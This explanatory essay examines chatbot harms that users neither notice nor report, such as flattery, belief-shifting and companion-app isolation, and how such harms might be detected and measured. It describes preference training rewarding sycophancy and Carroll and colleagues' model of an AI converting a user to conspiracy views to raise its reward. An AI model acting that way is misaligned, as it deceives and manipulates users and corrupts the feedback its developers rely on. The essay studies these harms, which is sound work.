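# Harms that chatbot users do not notice or report, and how to detect them

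## How complaints reach a developer and where harms drop out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can cause harm by giving dangerous instructions, strengthening false beliefs, or taking up so much of a person's emotional life that friendships fade. Developers and regulators learn of many such harms from user complaints, as the makers of other consumer products do. This works tolerably when users can see that something went wrong, but badly when they enjoy the effect, never detect it, are in no state to describe it, or experience the damage only years later. *Unreported harm* is harm that produces no complaint from the person harmed, whether or not that person notices it.

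### Complaint channels

A complaint channel is any route by which users tell a developer or an authority about a problem. The easiest to reach is the pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's version in May 2023. Clicking either thumb opened a text box with a few checkboxes, and users who asked for a second answer could rate it as better than, worse than or the same as the first. OpenAI hoped to hear about harms as well as quality. In the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, it ran a competition for free-form reports of risks, with $500 in credits for each winner.

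Many apps also have a separate way to report illegal or dangerous content. Support tickets go to another team, which probably deals mostly with passwords and refunds. App store reviews are public, but a star rating covers the whole app, and a developer can rarely match it to a conversation.

Other complaints go to a regulator instead of the company. In the United States, consumers can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. Gizmodo obtained a year's complaints about ChatGPT through a freedom-of-information request. There were 93, including some about cancelling a subscription or about fake ChatGPT sites. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that the agency held about 200 complaints about the major AI companies combined. At least seven complainants since November 2022 described severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises, according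 to *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm*, a press summary of reporting by WIRED. Some of them reportedly went to the FTC because they couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI.

Incident databases are public collections of AI failures. Researchers and volunteers compile them largely from news stories, so a case usually has to make the news before it is added. Lawsuits are the slowest channel but probably provide the most information, since a court can make a company hand over chat logs and internal messages. But a lawsuit requires a plaintiff with a provable injury and a lawyer willing to take the case.

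Of these channels, only thumbs ratings collect feedback in any volume, and even that volume is small. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), most of them members of Tencent's own product team, studied logs from a large Chinese assistant. In 40,000 sessions they found 65 explicit dislikes (0.16%), but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. Including users who skimmed an answer, dismissed it or complained in the chat, there were about 250 indirect signs of dissatisfaction for every click on the dislike button. The researchers had a language model check these indirect signs, but they are still guesses, and people also repeat questions for other reasons.

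Professional users rarely give feedback either. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant in the spring of 2025. Although the developers had good reason to want the tool improved, they rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations. Feedback rates vary a good deal with the setting, however. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 19% of conversations with a research chatbot contained at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. People who try a research demonstration presumably expect to give feedback, so 19% is not a good estimate for a commercial product.

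Complaints are still useful. They cost almost nothing to collect, can arrive within minutes, and reveal visible failures that nobody thought to test for. Of the 93 complaints that Gizmodo obtained, one was about feeding advice that made a puppy sick, and another was about washing machine cleaning instructions that led to burned skin. A safety team is unlikely to have tested for either in advance. Ratings have also helped with known problems. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, along with other labelled data, to reduce GPT-4's tendency to invent facts.

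Automated judges cannot yet replace users either. Hong and colleagues had 26 language models classify 2,000 exchanges as good or bad. Half of the exchanges had gone badly, judging by the user's own reaction. The best model recognized 65.1% of these bad exchanges, and the worst recognized 11.6%. A model the team trained on real user feedback reached 72.4%. Users' reactions evidently contain information that an outside reader of the same text misses.

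### The reporting chain

Between a harm and a usable report lie several steps, and a harm can drop out at each. The person must notice it, attribute it to the chatbot, decide to report it, and then be able to report it in a form that someone at the other end understands. As a formula:

reports = harms × P(notices) × P(attributes it to the product) × P(decides to report) × P(can report and is understood)

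Each probability is conditional on the step before. P(attributes), for example, is the probability that someone who noticed the harm also traces it to the chatbot. Multiplying all four gives the *capture rate*, the share of harms of one kind that a channel records.

Users may not notice a harm at all. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. Even when the harm is obvious, users may not connect it to the chatbot. Someone who has slept badly and seen less of friends for half a year may blame a job, a breakup or the winter. Users who do make the connection still have to interrupt what they are doing to report it. In Nam and colleagues' interpretation, the Google developers had too little motive to interrupt their work. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, lack of time or interest made up 26.9% of the reasons for not giving feedback,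 and not knowing that the option existed made up 34.6%.

A report that arrives may still be of little use. *Feedback by Design* (2026) finds written feedback in 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations, much of it ambiguous or incomplete. Some complaints to the regulator are harder to assess. One in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a release of the original texts, accuses ChatGPT of four escalating waves of threats, with images of a noose and an electric chair, and of forging a promissory note. Without the conversation, an official cannot tell whether the model produced all this unprompted, whether the user asked for part of it, or whether the account is itself a symptom of distress.

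Some assumed numbers show how quickly the losses multiply. None of the percentages below is a measurement.

| Case | Harmed | Notice | Attribute | Decide | Can report, understood | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately visible harm | 1,000 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 12 |
| Harm that almost nobody notices | 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Obvious injury, such as a burn | 50 | 90% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 9.7 |

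In the top row, 300 of the 1,000 victims notice the harm, 120 of those blame the chatbot, 24 decide to report it, and 12 of their reports reach the developer. If only 2% notice, the developer should expect fewer than one report from 1,000 victims. The burn produces nearly as many reports as the moderately visible harm, although it affects a twentieth as many people, so a team that ranks its problems by complaint count will get the order wrong.

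Estimating the number of victims from the number of reports is also unreliable. Twelve reports could mean 1,000 victims if 30% notice the harm, or 15,000 if 2% do, and a developer can't tell which from the reports alone. A better reporting form doesn't help much when most of the loss comes early in the chain. If every user who decided to report could do so and be understood, reports would rise from 12 to 24 in the top row and from 0.8 to 1.6 in the middle row.

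The formula leaves out reports from people other than the user, which are most of the reports for some harms. In one complaint that Gizmodo obtained, a parent alleged that ChatGPT had fed their son's delusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) notes that friends, relatives and journalists documented some of the cases that the press came to call "AI psychosis". Such reports depend on the victim having someone nearby who is paying attention, and the users at greatest risk may well be those who live alone.

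### Why dissatisfied users leave without a word

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of silent customers in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a product gets worse, customers can leave ("exit") or complain in the hope of improvement ("voice"). Loyalty to the firm makes them less likely to leave, which can make them more likely to complain. Complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, and any improvement also benefits customers who did not complain. Leaving is easy when a rival product is readily available, and most chatbot users can open one in another browser tab.

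In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, for discussion of flattery and excessive agreement. The posts and comments came from the second half of 2025. Some users who had noticed the behavior wrote custom instructions to suppress it or trained themselves to skip the compliments. Others moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with an AI. They discussed the problem with one another on the forum. A developer might find traces of the custom instructions in its logs, but when users leave, it sees only a drop in usage. Nam and colleagues point out that usage figures arrive late and don't show why usage changed.

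When a user stops replying, the reason is just as hard to tell. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since people often stop once they have what they wanted. But angry people stop too. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints that users had typed into the chat, and over 83% of the interactions ended right after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem.

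Hirschman's scheme explains much of the missing feedback, but it applies to customers who know the product has got worse. Users who have not noticed a harm have no reason to leave or complain. The Reddit study has the same limit, because only people who had noticed the flattery could post about it. Even their opinions were split, with 9.96% of the discussion positive about the behaviour and 9.46% negative by a rough keyword count. Hirschman also observed that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and the company then loses their complaints. If that holds for chatbots, the users who remain to rate responses thumbs up or down will tend to be those who like the flattery or do not notice it.

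### How ratings enter training

Developers use ratings to train chatbots as well as to find faults. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the *preference model*, to predict their choices. The preference model gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, which teaches it to give the kinds of answers people reliably prefer, whether their reasons are good or bad.

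People often prefer agreement. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the facts warrant, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe human feedback as one of its sources. They add that most preference data record what people like when they choose, which can differ from what serves them over a year. Developers now also train on synthetic examples generated from written principles, but Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central.

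Thumbs can feed the same process, though developers know this causes complications. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how Meta trains its conversational characters, describes models that predict whether a user will click thumbs up. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or good night, so a model trained on those clicks learned to favour pleasantries. Users also gave no thumbs up when the assistant asked a useful clarifying question, but did for the final answer, which taught the model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, Meta's team stopped optimizing directly for predicted thumbs and kept the predictions as one extra score when choosing among candidate answers.

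Users can therefore approve of a harm they enjoy, which misleads the developer more than silence would. Suppose a chatbot flatters 1,000 people about plans that will fail, 2% of them click thumbs up, and the chance of a complaint is the one in the table's middle row. The developer receives 20 approvals and, most likely, no complaint. The flattery then looks like a success on the developer's dashboard, and training on this feedback rewards it. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this in real products, where conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or choices received above-average approval.

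### Four classes of unreported harm

Unreported harms fall into four classes, according to why no complaint arrives.

| Class | Example | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Effects users like | A founder shows a chatbot a weak business plan, reads that it is brilliant, and clicks thumbs up | The founder sees nothing to report |
| Influence and errors users do not notice | A voter asks for a summary of a ballot measure and comes away leaning to one side, unaware of any push | Noticing |
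| Harm to users who cannot report | A man in a delusional episode takes the chatbot's agreement as proof that strangers follow him | Noticing, and being able to report and be understood |
| Damage that comes late | A student has a chatbot write every essay for two years, then cannot write one in an examination | Attribution, long after the use |

Real cases can fall into more than one class. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' data had felt sure of a project because ChatGPT praised it. That confidence was pleasant while it lasted, but the user later came to see the praise as a design feature and abandoned the project with no motivation left.

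To find harms of this kind, researchers have to measure and compare what happens to different groups of users, because no user can know how the same months would have gone without the chatbot. A *randomized trial* assigns people to conditions by chance, such as a flattering or a neutral version of a chatbot. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the version. A *cohort study* follows the same people over time as they use whatever they like. It can run for years and observe ordinary life, but the heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. If they are lonelier after a year, they may have turned to the chatbot because they were already lonely.

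Both kinds of study usually report their results as an *effect size*, the difference between groups measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The symbol is *d* for a comparison of two averages and often β for a result from a regression, a statistical model that can adjust for factors such as age and earlier loneliness. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and one group averages 2 points more than the other, *d* is 0.2.

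Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, and hardly anyone could feel a 2-point change in loneliness and trace it to a chatbot. But if scores follow a bell curve and 2.3% of people are past the threshold for severe loneliness, a shift of that size across the population raises the share to 3.6%, or about 13,000 more people per million users.

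## Deciding whether an effect users accept or never notice is a harm

A two-point rise in loneliness is worth finding only if loneliness is bad for people, including those who say they don't mind it. Investigators have to decide what is bad for people before they measure anything, because that determines whether they measure mood, friendships, accuracy of belief or something else. A developer who relies on user ratings assumes that whatever users approve of is good for them. Philosophers argued about such cases long before chatbots existed. They still disagree, but their arguments show fairly precisely where their verdicts differ.

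### Comparing a life with and without the product

The most common definition of harm, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, is that an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) calls an event overall harmful for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, meaning the one most like ours. "Overall" allows for mixed effects, such as an operation that hurts but saves the patient. By this definition, six months of using a chatbot harmed someone if the same six months would have gone better for them without it. A randomized trial estimates this difference, but only as an average over a group.

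*When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* quotes a related definition of harming from Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984): "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". An interest is a stake in how something turns out, and people have stakes in things they never hear about. If a colleague secretly ruins an employee's reputation and she stops being promoted, she has lost something even if she never learns why.

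In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley rejected the counterfactual account of harm, though he thought it the most plausible one. In one of his counterexamples, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by changing his mind. Bradley finds this implausible, since merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, on the grounds that the Joker harmed Robin a little by causing him to go without the clubs, and Batman's change of mind had the same effect.

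*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) offers an answer more useful for chatbots. We tend to speak of harm when something prevents a better outcome that was already going to happen, and of a failure to benefit when someone would have had to act to bring the better outcome about. A chatbot that never suggests phoning a friend has failed to benefit a lonely user, but it has harmed her if it talks her out of a call she was about to make.

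Backup causes are a worse problem for this account. Suppose a chatbot flatters a man who would otherwise have used a rival product and heard the same flattery there. He would have been no better off without the first chatbot, so the account implies that it did him no harm. The rival's maker could offer the same defence. Partly because of such cases, Bradley concluded that moral theory should stop appealing to harm.

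Investigators can't follow him, because regulators and courts will keep asking about harm, but they can state what they are comparing the model with. The claim "This model harmed users" is incomplete without a comparison, such as "compared with no chatbot" or "compared with the same model trained to flatter less". Comparing two versions of one model also avoids most of the backup problem, since the developer controls both. *Some Acts Really Harm* argues that some acts are simply harmful, against Alastair Norcross's view that whether an act is harmful depends on which alternative the context makes relevant. Whoever is right, Norcross's view is the safer working assumption for designing a study.

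An investigator still has to define "better off". In *Harm*, de Villiers-Botha (2017) argues that the counterfactual account isn't neutral between theories of what makes a life go well, so the investigator can't adopt it and settle that question later.

### Three theories of well-being and three users

Parfit (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three families in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists think the best life is the happiest one. Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled, and the more plausible versions count only desires about one's own life. Objective-list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge and the development of one's abilities as good things, and deception and manipulation as bad things.

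Parfit illustrates how the three families of theories about well-being differ with the example of a man who strongly wants not to be deceived. If other people deceive him and he never finds out, hedonists see no loss, because his experience hasn't changed. Desire theorists think his life has gone worse because he didn't get what he wanted. Objective-list theorists agree that it has gone worse, but they think people want to avoid deception because it is bad for them, not the other way round.

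*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) provides the standard test of whether such unfelt losses count. It describes a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank believing it was real. If only experience mattered, you should plug in for life. Nozick thought most of us would refuse because we want to do things, be a certain kind of person, and be in contact with reality. His 1989 version includes an example much closer to chatbots. Few parents would wish their child a happy life in which critics and friends only pretended to admire the child's art, even if the child never found out.

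Surveys support Nozick less firmly than textbooks used to suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers refused to plug in, but about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, 55% chose the machine. People seem to favour whatever life is already under way. This weakens both Nozick's argument and the evidence from contented users, who may prefer life with the chatbot partly because they are used to it.

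Later philosophers compare two lives that feel identical, though one rests on deception. Most people seem to think the life without deception is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that people may be making a moral judgment, because that life also does more good for the world. The intuition therefore doesn't refute hedonism. But an investigator who counts only felt effects leaves out something most people say they care about.

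The following three cases are hypothetical. A chatbot tells an amateur composer that his symphony is a masterpiece. He believes it, shows the score to nobody else, and is happier for years. A woman spends her evenings with a companion app and now sees one friend instead of five, but she is content. A columnist drafts articles on school funding with an assistant whose suggestions favor one side. After some months her opinion has changed, and she believes she reached it through her own reasoning.

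| Theory | Composer | Companion-app user | Columnist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Benefit | No harm, if she is as happy as she would have been otherwise | No harm |
| Fulfilled desires | Harm, if he wanted an honest opinion | Depends on what she wants for her life as a whole | Harm, if she wants to make up her own mind |
| Objective goods | Deception, to weigh against the pleasure | Harm, if friendship is on the list | Manipulation, even if her new opinion is correct |

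The chatbot's flattery deprived the composer of a true answer to his question, and perhaps of the better symphony he would have written after honest criticism. It did not frustrate his desire for his symphony to be good, because the symphony would be no better if the chatbot had said nothing.

Whether a desire theorist would say the companion app harms its user depends on which desires count. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense craving each morning, which the addict can always satisfy because the supply is guaranteed. If we add up fulfilled desires, the addict gains, because every day brings another strong desire and its fulfilment. Parfit finds this absurd and prefers to count only "global" desires, which are about one's life, or a part of it, taken as a whole. On that view, the user's opening the app every night would be weak evidence that it is good for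 her, and the test would be whether she would rather have a life with more friends in it.

She might be glad of whichever life she had. Parfit considers someone choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear* who would regret neither choice. He suggests asking which choice the person would be more strongly glad to have made. Applying this test to the app means comparing her mild contentment with how similar people who kept their friends feel about their lives, which requires a comparison group.

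### Contentment that adapts to less

The loss itself may have produced her contentment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour to illustrate *adaptive preferences*. People with such preferences have come to want only what they can get, without choosing or noticing the change. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that the grapes really are sour. One sign of adaptation is that the old desire returns when the option does. If the companion-app user starts getting invitations again and accepts every one, she had probably adapted, whereas someone who had learned that she prefers solitude would go on declining.

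Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who did not regard themselves as malnourished until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with. They then began to demand clean water and electricity. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing, and proposes a list of central capabilities, things every person should be *able* to do or be. A person who could have friends but prefers not to has therefore lost no capability on the list. An investigator applying this approach to companion apps would check whether users can still make and keep friends, as well as how many they have.

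Both accounts are easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes another person's preferences can call them adaptive. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), sets stricter conditions. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that discourage flourishing, and we have reason to think they would give it up after reflection and in better conditions. Khader also wants outsiders to talk with the people concerned instead of diagnosing them from a distance. Researchers can meet this standard by interviewing users and seeing what they want when they have alternatives.

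L. W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that a life goes well for someone who is happy with it, provided that the happiness is informed and autonomous. Information matters if it would change how the person feels about her life, and happiness is not autonomous if it rests on values that someone instilled by manipulation. Sumner's example is a woman who has relied for years on a faithless partner. She was happy, and once she learns the truth, it is up to her to decide how much that happiness was worth. This test of *informed endorsement* works well for the composer, because we can tell him that the model praises nearly every score it sees and ask whether he still values those years.

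### When the product has changed what the user wants

Informed endorsement works only if the user judges fairly, and months of chatbot use may have changed her standards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically by giving each person a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores the AI's actions. Those actions can also change the person's state, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

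In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy material to a man named Bob. By his original standards each showing scores −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, by whose standards each scores +100. After three showings, the total depends on whose standards apply:

- Bob's standards at each moment, Σ R_θt: −100 + 100 + 100 = +100
- Bob's original standards, Σ R_θ0: −100 − 100 − 100 = −300
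- Bob's final standards, Σ R_θH: 100 + 100 + 100 = +300

An AI trained to maximize the moment-by-moment score will therefore convert Bob whenever it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training on human comparisons resembles scoring by final standards, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Sticking to the user's original standards also has risks. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. An AI that kept acting on his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

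Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the standard. All of them either reward some influence that seems objectionable or are so cautious that the AI might do nothing in many settings. Their most cautious rule requires that EU_θ(AI) ≥ EU_θ(no action) for every state θ the person could reach, where EU is the expected total score. This means that no version of the person may expect to be worse off than if the AI had done nothing. Bob's case fails this rule, and so would a good deal of education and therapy. These are toy examples with invented scores, and the analysis assumes that the scores are known, which real investigators can't do. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, so the numbers alone can't separate indoctrination from education.

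Choosing a research instrument also means choosing which standards to judge an effect by. A questionnaire given before first use records users' original standards, thumbs ratings record their standards at the time of each rating, and an exit survey records their final ones. A control group shows the standards that people develop without the product, which one of the eight rules uses. An investigator can collect all four. If users would have hated the outcome beforehand but are content with it now, whether it is a harm is in dispute, and an honest investigator will say so instead of reporting only the exit survey.

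### The charge of paternalism

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the use of power over someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* presents it as a major objection to laws that steer citizens away from unworthy pursuits. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people know their own circumstances far better than any official does, and care far more about their own lives. He added that people develop judgment only by using it, and that a society learns which ways of living are good by letting people try them.

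The charge is serious when applied to chatbots. Unlike the investigator, the companion-app user knows what her friends were like. They may have been unkind, or illness may make every visit an ordeal. An investigator who records her smaller circle as a harm is telling an adult that she is wrong about her own life. The theory of adaptive preferences makes this worse, because it lets the investigator treat any answer she gives as evidence of harm, even that she is content. The people who make such judgments are also likely to be educated and to have plenty of friends, and they may mistake their own way of living for the standard. Once a regulator accepts that contented users can be victims, it is also hard to set a limit on what it may take away from them.

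One reply is that the company shaping a user's beliefs is a separate party, so if the composer's chatbot misleads him, one party has harmed another and Mill's principle allows intervention. This reply is weaker for the companion app, which the woman chose and keeps choosing. But Mill also allowed an official to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg developed this into *soft paternalism*, which permits interference with choices that are not really voluntary, for instance because the person lacks a crucial fact. Soft paternalism could also cover the columnist, since she never chose to have her opinion changed.

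Developers also can't stay neutral, because they have to train a model to behave in some way, and training it on approval isn't neutral either. Investigators can answer the complaint that adaptive preferences explain everything by looking for evidence that could go either way, such as whether the wish for company returns when company is available. These replies don't help an investigator who appeals to a list of goods to override a person's informed and stable contentment, and I think Mill's charge succeeds against that investigator.

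This argument is persuasive largely because it confuses whether something is a harm with whether anyone may prevent it. Hanna insists that the counterfactual account explains what makes an event harmful, not how strong the reasons against it are. Following Bradley, he warns against using disapproval to decide what counts as harm. A falling boulder harms the person it hits just as a pushed one would, although nobody is to blame. Similarly, some people would have to be paid to give up a product that makes them less happy, and their unhappiness is a finding even if nobody has the right to take the product away. A developer can respond with a warning or an optional setting, which needs less justification than removing a feature people chose.

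### Three criteria for an investigator

*Would the user endorse the effect on learning how it came about?* This is Sumner's test. An investigator can apply it after a study by explaining the influence to participants and asking what they think of it. For instance, the investigator could show the columnist how the assistant's suggestions leaned, then ask whether she minds and whether she still holds the opinion. The test relies on users' own values, so it fails when the product has changed those values, as it did Bob's. People may also defend an opinion because they have held it for months, or resent an influence they would have accepted had someone mentioned it earlier. Someone in a delusional episode can't give a reliable answer.

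*Is an outcome the user cares about worse than it would have been without the product?* This criterion takes its comparison from the counterfactual account and its choice of outcome from a desire theory. Ideally, users say what they care about before they start using the product, and researchers use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without it. The criterion has the same backup problem as the counterfactual account, and it gets harder to apply as people who use no chatbot become rarer and less typical. It also misses losses that users don't care about, which an objective-list theorist may consider the worst ones. A group average can't show which individuals the product harmed, and it can hide harm to a few people when many others benefit.

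One criterion is whether the influence bypassed the user's judgment. Manipulation is on Parfit's list of objective bads, and a desire theorist can object to it on behalf of anyone who wants to make up her own mind. If the columnist's view shifts because the assistant completes her sentences in one direction, while the arguments she has read favour neither side, she probably did not change her mind by weighing reasons. This criterion does not require a worse outcome, so it can count influence toward a true belief as a harm. But it is too broad, since a teacher's enthusiasm or a friend's kind tone also works partly without argument. It also misses the case of a user who reasons carefully from false information that the chatbot supplied. Sharma and colleagues' idea of situational disempowerment also covers that case, because it applies when a user's beliefs depart from reality or her judgments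 and actions depart from her own values.

The answers will often conflict. The companion-app user might endorse how she spends her evenings after a full explanation, and nothing might have bypassed her judgment. But she might also have fewer friendships than the comparison group, though she named friendships as important before she began. Investigators should report each answer separately and say whether they relied on her preferences before or after use. A reader who thinks only her present view counts can then reject the finding about friendships without rejecting the data.

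## Estimating what share of harms complaints capture

If an investigator counts lost friendships as a harm and finds 60 cases in the developer's complaint log, the capture rate is 60 divided by the total number of users who had the same experience. That total can't be determined from the log, so the investigator needs a second source of data from an active search for cases, usually a survey of randomly chosen users. Drug regulators, criminologists and at least one social media company have made this kind of comparison, and they have usually found that complaints missed many cases.

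### Drug reactions

Doctors who suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it to a national authority, but reporting is mostly voluntary. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%, so the typical capture rate was about 6%.

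Serious reactions were mostly missed too. In general practice, the median share of missed reactions was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. Each of these comparisons rests on only five studies. In another 19 studies, of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

Capture rates also differ widely between places. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Over six years, the national programme received reports of 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. The reactions were similarly severe, so the difference probably lies in local reporting habits. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse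 Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked under-reporting to what professionals know and think about reporting.

Comparing totals without matching individual cases can give a misleading estimate. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions*, compared British reports of adverse drug reactions for 1996–2000 with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. The ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0 to 130%. A true capture rate can't exceed 100%, so for some reactions the hospital records must also have missed cases or classified them differently.

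### Crime

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of people aged 12 or older whether anyone has committed a crime against them, and whether the police heard about it. Because the same person answers both questions, the Bureau doesn't need to match survey answers to police files. For 2024, the Bureau (2025) estimated 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, of which the police heard about 11.2, or 48%.

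Reporting rates vary widely around the average, depending on the crime. According to the bureau's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, police heard about 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Counting only the crimes reported to police would therefore overstate robbery relative to rape and sexual assault by a factor of about three.

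Even this survey, which has run since 1973, gives unsteady figures. Only about 49% of the people selected in 2024 answered (Lohr 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*), and the published margins of error don't account for the possibility that the rest had different experiences. The bureau had also cut the sample, which widened those margins. The share of violent crime that was reported, excluding simple assault, jumped from about half to over 60% in a single year (Jeff Asher, *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*). Some of that jump may be noise, and a developer with a much smaller survey should expect more of it.

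### Bad experiences on Instagram

The closest precedent for chatbots comes from Meta. Arturo Béjar ran user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, describes figures he sent to Mark Zuckerberg in 2021. In surveys, 51% of users said they had had a negative experience on Instagram in the past week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down.

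According to Instagram's slides on the survey, which entered the court record in 2024, Meta called it the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) and ran it on a random sample of users in the summer of 2021. The Record reported that the sample was about 238,000 users. Each person answered questions about five issues, drawn at random from a list of 22. Anyone who had experienced at least one of them in the past week then answered follow-up questions about one, such as where it happened, how often, and what they did next. The most common response was to block or mute the account, followed by closing Instagram.

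In the slides, 51.6% of people had at least one issue, which is presumably the source of Béjar's 51%. But the 22 issues include seeing too many ads, having the app crash, and feeling that too few people see one's posts. Someone whose app crashed has no offending content to report, so a 1% capture rate for all "negative experiences" is weak evidence of the capture rate for sexual advances. Each person also answered questions about only five issues, so the share with at least one of the 22 must be higher than 51.6%. A developer who copies this design should calculate a separate capture rate for each kind of harm, as the crime survey does.

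In public, Meta preferred a figure it calls *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views in which the content breaks its rules. Meta calculates it by reviewing samples of content, so it doesn't depend on complaints, but it leaves out harmful content that the rules don't cover. At a trial in August 2026, Béjar testified that the harm was "100 to 400 times" what prevalence accounted for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026). One of his examples was a video that cuts off as a body falls, which distresses viewers without breaking a rule. He had told the Senate that well over 90% of the problems users reported before 2015 involved no rule violation. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider.

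The ratio of 100 to 400 needs care because it compares different units. UNN's *Whistleblower claimed that teenagers encountered harmful content hundreds of times more often*, relaying the BBC, gives Meta's published figure for graphic and violent content as 0.01–0.02%. That is a share of views, whereas the survey measured the share of people affected in a week. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week and each has a 0.01% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of seeing at least one that does is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%, which is 950 times the 0.01% figure. Real exposure is less evenly spread, but the difference in units alone could produce much of the gap. The narrow rules that Béjar criticized may produce the rest, and his ratio can't separate the two effects.

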